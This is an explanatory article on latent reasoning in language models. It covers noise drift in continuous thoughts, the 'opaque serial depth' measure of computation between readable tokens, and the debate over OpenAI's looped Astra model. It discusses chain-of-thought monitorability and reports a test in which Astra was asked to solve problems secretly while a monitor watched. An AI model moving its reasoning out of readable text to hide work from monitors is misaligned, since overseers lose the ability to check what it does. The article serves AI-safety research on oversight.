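For a vector of 4,096 numbers, the noise is 0.16 with 100 stored values and 0.49 with 1,000. A layer that treats anything above 0.5 as present would make fewer than one mistake per thousand readings in the first case and about 150 per thousand in the second. Training can find better directions than random ones, so these figures are only a rough guide. Crowding doesn't seem to explain why Liang and Pan's latent model lost results on longer lists, since adding vectors didn't help.

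When a model feeds a vector back into itself, small errors can also carry over from step to step. Zou and colleagues model this by adding a little random noise at every step. If each step multiplies existing errors by L, then after M steps the expected squared error, relative to that of one step, is

(1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²)

After 20 steps, the error is about 5 if L is 0.9, exactly 20 if L is 1, and over 3,300 if L is 1.2. As Zou and colleagues stress, the error grows even when L is below 1, but it then levels off, at about 5.3 for L = 0.9. Whether drift ruins the result therefore depends on L, which training can change. Huginn, the looped model that starts from random numbers, still produces sensible answers, so a loop can learn to discard some noise.

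Drift can also take a model outside the range of inputs it has learned to handle. *CoTS* (2026) describes this problem in methods that feed back a blend of several token vectors, which can make the output repetitive or unstable. Ouro lost accuracy when it ran for more loops than in training, possibly for a similar reason.

### Whether choosing a token removes noise

Digital storage handles noise by rounding. A memory chip that should hold a 1 may read 0.93, but the circuit restores it to 1 before passing it on, so the error doesn't build up. Zou and colleagues argue that choosing a token does the same for a language model. If the correct token still has the highest score, the next column starts from the same vector as it would have without the noise. Raju and Netrapalli also suggest this, and count it as an advantage of reasoning in tokens that should be weighed against the benefits of continuous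 thought.

How much noise a choice can absorb depends on the gap between the two highest scores. If the top token has probability P, the gap is at least

ln( P / (1 − P) )

The log-odds are 4.6 for a probability of 99% and only 0.4 for 60%. The argument works best when the model takes the most probable token, because random sampling can pick a wrong token even without noise. If noise does push a wrong digit over the threshold, the model reads that digit back, and nothing in the token marks it as doubtful.

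Zou and colleagues tested the idea by adding noise to two versions of GPT-2, one that wrote its steps and one that used six continuous thoughts. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the written version stayed flat up to a certain noise level and then fell sharply. The accuracy of the continuous-thought version began to fall at the smallest amount of noise, although this version was less sensitive to noise on ProsQA.

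The experiment's setup favours writing, however, because in the written version the noise went into the state just before the choice of token, where rounding can remove it completely. Noise in lower layers would also enter the KV cache, where later columns would read it whatever token the model wrote. The experiment also doesn't show that natural errors in a trained model behave like random noise. Raju and Netrapalli's own results suggest that rounding has limits, because their models wrote tokens at every step and still accumulated errors through attention.

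The benefit doesn't require words, since the slot vectors in Zhu and colleagues' multiplication model are as discrete as written digits and worked as well. A model could also round only some of its results. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) tests VITAL, a method that mixes hidden steps with a few written tokens. With noise added to a one-billion-parameter Llama model, VITAL lost less accuracy on GSM8K than Coconut did. In another model trained with VITAL, numbers made up a much larger share of the written tokens than they do in an ordinary chain of thought.

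## Counting the sequential steps a model can take between readable tokens

The designs described so far differ in how much a model can compute before a result has to appear as a token. A standard transformer runs each of its layers once, a looped one runs them several times, and a model that feeds vectors back may not have to write anything until it answers. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed a single measure for all of these designs, which they call opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of sequential computation a model can carry out without passing through a point that a person can read.

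The three Google DeepMind researchers wanted a more precise version of Korbak and colleagues' argument that long reasoning has to pass through the text. The original argument relies on counting layers, but "layer" is loosely defined. It isn't obvious, for example, whether an operation that rescales a vector counts as a separate layer, or whether an attention layer is deeper than a plain matrix multiplication. The researchers avoid these questions by counting gates in a circuit, as complexity theorists do.

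### From layers to gates

Each gate can combine two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to a single number. The depth of a network f is then

depth(f) = minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path through C

The number of gates in C may grow only polynomially with the number of weights in the network. Without this limit, any network could count as shallow, because a huge table could list the right output for every possible input.

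The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of computation leading to any readable point from the readable points before it. In an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens.

Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network. But the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound on the depth of the shallowest one, and the network's own code describes such a circuit. The algorithm follows every path from one readable point to the next and adds up the operations along each one. A sum of n numbers counts as log₂ n steps, rounded up, because a circuit can add pairs of numbers at the same time.

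Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the sequential steps in a small network with one input, two layers of four units and one output. The first layer multiplies the input by four weights at the same time (one step) and applies a simple function to each product (one step). Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (one step), adds the products in pairs (two steps) and applies the function (one step). The output takes one step to multiply and two to add, so the total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

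They did the same calculation by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models and also wrote a program that does it automatically.

| Gemma 3 model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

These figures are for the longest text each model accepts, but text length has little effect on them. For the smallest model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the length raises the bound by eight steps. The program's bounds are about 28% too high because it misses some simplifications, but it takes seconds, while calculating by hand can take hours.

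These are only upper bounds, so small differences between designs may not mean much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, are probably shallower than ordinary ones. Their example had a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, but it also had 28 layers instead of 48 and a much shorter text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) later reported the opposite order for the Gemma 4 family, with 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for a slightly larger ordinary one.

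### One small model in three designs

A rule of thumb from Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, makes it easier to compare designs. They work mostly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and use a slightly different kind of gate. For a standard transformer they get

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the hidden vectors and S is the length of the text. Suppose the four-layer model from the pointer example has vectors of 1,024 numbers and reads up to 1,024 tokens. Both logarithms are 10, so each layer contributes 40 + 10 + 17 = 67 steps and the whole model 268.

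| Design | Passes through the layers between readable points | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, answers immediately | 1 | 268 |
| Standard, writes nine tokens and then answers | 1 | 268 |
| Looped three times for each token | 3 | 804 |
| Feeds back nine vectors and then answers | 10 | 2,680 |

The second and fourth models both make ten passes in a row, but the second writes a readable token between passes, so its longest unreadable stretch is one pass. If each model took 999 intermediate steps instead of nine, the longest unreadable stretch would still be 268 sequential steps in the second model but would grow to 268,000 in the fourth.

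Looping multiplies a model's depth by the number of loops, which developers usually cap. But Sheffield and colleagues point out that the depth can grow with every token if a looped model shares stored keys and values between loops. Ouro appears to do this when it keeps only the last loop's keys and values to save memory. The first loop at a new position can then read what the last loop stored at the previous position, so a result can pass from a later loop to an earlier one without becoming a token.

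Recurrent layers, which some models add to attention, show why the definition refers to the shallowest circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that the depth of these layers generally grows in proportion to the length of the text. But for some popular kinds, a parallel method gets the same result in far fewer sequential steps, so Sheffield and colleagues count those models as only moderately deeper than a transformer. A model that stores vectors in a permanent memory and keeps rewriting them has no fixed limit on its depth, because each stored vector can build on all the earlier ones.

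### A model that is either 1.1 or 28.6 times as deep

All these figures depend on which points count as readable. Engels and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, encountered this problem with DiffusionGemma, a version of Gemma 4. The model fills a canvas of 256 positions with random tokens and revises the whole canvas up to 48 times, until the text settles, instead of writing from left to right.

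Between revisions, the model passes on the current tokens and one vector for each position. That vector is an average of the vectors for all tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, it passes on 0.6 times the vector for "cat" plus 0.4 times the vector for "dog".

| Model | Upper bound | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
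| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate state readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate state unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last figure is the depth if the model makes all 48 revisions. It usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce its depth to about a third of that, still nine or ten times Gemma 4's.

To find out which row applies, Engels and colleagues limited each vector to information about either the eight most probable tokens at its position or every token with a probability above 3%. With either restriction, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, maths and science. They then examined the remaining tokens in 800 replies to real users' prompts. Most of those above the 3% threshold were the final token for that position or a neighbouring one, or something similar in meaning. The eight most probable tokens included many that made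 no obvious sense, probably because the model was often nearly certain of the first and the other seven were arbitrary.

This is decent evidence that the intermediate state mostly consists of guesses about the final text, which supports the figure of 1.1. Engels and colleagues warn that it may not hold for other designs or after a lot of reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers.

The reasoning that connects intermediate states may be unreadable even if every state is readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a draft that reads "The answer is 8" followed by one that reads "The answer is 7". A reader can tell that the model changed its best guess, but not why. A written chain often includes the reason, because it imitates how people write out their reasoning. The depth count doesn't reflect this difference.

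### A criterion that works before training

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to judge whether a point is readable. One is to test whether people, or another model, can answer questions about the reasoning from that point alone. The other is to look at what training optimised it for. A point trained to imitate human text is probably readable, but this becomes less likely as training adds other incentives.

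Sheffield and colleagues turn the second approach into a stricter rule. A point counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- Pretraining taught the model to produce text, or other media that people understand, at that point.
- The model can output only tokens that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few markers with a known purpose.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data, for example by training it to encode its hidden vectors as words.

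Coconut fails the second condition because it outputs vectors. The two teams disagree about some other designs.

| What the model passes on | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A chain of thought shaped by reinforcement learning | Probably readable for now | Readable, even if it becomes garbled |
| A weighted mixture of several tokens | Readable | Unreadable |
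| Continuous thoughts | Depends on training | Unreadable |
| Drafts from a diffusion model that passes on only text | Readable | Readable |

Sheffield and colleagues count DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model because it passes forward mixtures as well as text. They do so despite the evidence from Engels and colleagues, whose kind of analysis they expect to work less well on larger models.

Sheffield and colleagues count even a garbled chain of thought as readable because they want developers to be able to work out the depth before training a model, when nobody can know how legible its text will be. The same choice means that gradual deletion, which trains a model to skip its written steps, leaves the depth unchanged.

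By this measure, the depth of open models closely follows their number of layers, because doubling the layers doubles the depth, while doubling the length of the vectors adds only four steps per layer. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Depth in open models has grown slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used for each token, so a model needs about 16 times as many of these parameters to become twice as deep. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth will double every three to four years if this pattern and the growth in training compute continue. Running the layers twice would double depth immediately.

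Two recent Chinese models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are much deeper than other models relative to their number of layers. Kimi-K3 uses recurrent layers, and Sheffield and colleagues think its extra depth is a real, if limited, concern. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's extra depth is an artefact of two long normalisation procedures that run in every layer. Together they add 12,200 steps to the count, but each works on only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't carry out any reasoning worth worrying about.

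The measured depth also depends on the choice of gates. Sheffield and colleagues let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so they can merge several operations into one. They get a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated. They therefore recommend that companies that keep their designs secret report depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's.

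### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

These definitions began to matter in practice in September 2026, when the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used recurrent depth, another name for looping. Several safety researchers were alarmed, though some worried less about Astra than about the precedent (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*). Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that the company would be crossing one of the industry's few red lines if the report was true. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, argued that other companies might take the technique further even if OpenAI didn't.

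OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation graph was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that monitoring a model through its chain of thought was becoming harder, but for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure and report such changes.

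Pachocki's figure is useful but leaves much open. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, so outsiders can't convert his figure into a depth. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. As Greenblatt objected in comments quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, Pachocki's statement would still be true if OpenAI could easily increase the number of loops later.

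Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, thinks the reaction to looping is overblown, because looping only reuses layers and the model still writes its chain of thought. He compares it to Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice and so behaves much like one with 44. Nanbeige's developers found that more than two passes brought hardly any benefit and made training much more expensive. This is some reason to doubt that companies will soon run hundreds of loops.

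OpenAI measured Astra's behaviour. In the system card, it reports that a second model reading only the chain of thought was less able to tell what Astra had done than what GPT-5.6 Sol had done. This was mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains, including more that were empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests but remained in two.

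Shorter chains of thought fit the view that reasoning is moving out of the text. Raschka accepts that a model with more passes may need to write fewer intermediate tokens, but argues that making a model larger would have the same effect. Tests that allow no chain of thought also suggest that Astra does more reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra's time horizon on maths without written reasoning at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, though it warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

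Astra is much better than Sol at following instructions about its own chain of thought, such as alternating capital and small letters. Among chains of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 61% of the time and Sol 16%. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture didn't cause this improvement. That statement doesn't directly cover the ability to answer without a chain of thought, although OpenAI found that the two abilities had risen together.

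Astra still seems to need written reasoning for long problems. OpenAI chose maths problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and asked it to solve them secretly while working on software. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions always detected that it was doing so.

### Depth and ability can come apart

Opaque serial depth limits what a model could compute between readable points, but it doesn't show that the model computes anything useful there. By the rule of thumb, Qwen2.5-7B has a depth of about 2,000 on a short prompt, yet after fine-tuning it could trace branches of only three nodes in a star graph. This is partly because a single useful operation, such as looking up a link, takes many gates, and partly because training doesn't teach a model to use all of its depth.

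A model's ability to reason without writing out steps can therefore grow much faster than its depth. GPT-4 answered fewer than one in ten of Greenblatt's two-step questions this way. Astra, which has at most twice GPT-4's depth if Pachocki is right, could answer similar questions with four or five steps.

Doubling the depth may, however, have a larger effect than it seems. The post on Astra's architecture cites an estimate from *Think Fast* that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double its time horizon without written reasoning. At that rate, twice as many layers would lengthen the horizon about sixfold, nearly as large as the increase from Sol to Astra on maths. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from open models that also differed in other ways, and repeating a layer probably helps less than adding a new one. Still, a twofold increase in depth is too large to rule out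 as a cause.

A depth limit also has to be very low before it excludes much. The same post quotes Geoffrey Irving, who had asked experts on circuit complexity about this and concluded that a limit in the hundreds was no real limit. Irving probably meant layers. For example, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction can track 262,144 shuffles with 80 layers.

The count also ignores how much computation happens in parallel. A thousand copies of a model that exchange vectors could have the same opaque serial depth as one copy running alone for the same time, but would do far more unreadable computation in total. Sheffield and colleagues suggest tracking that total separately, as the largest amount of computation that any group of models does without passing its results through readable text.
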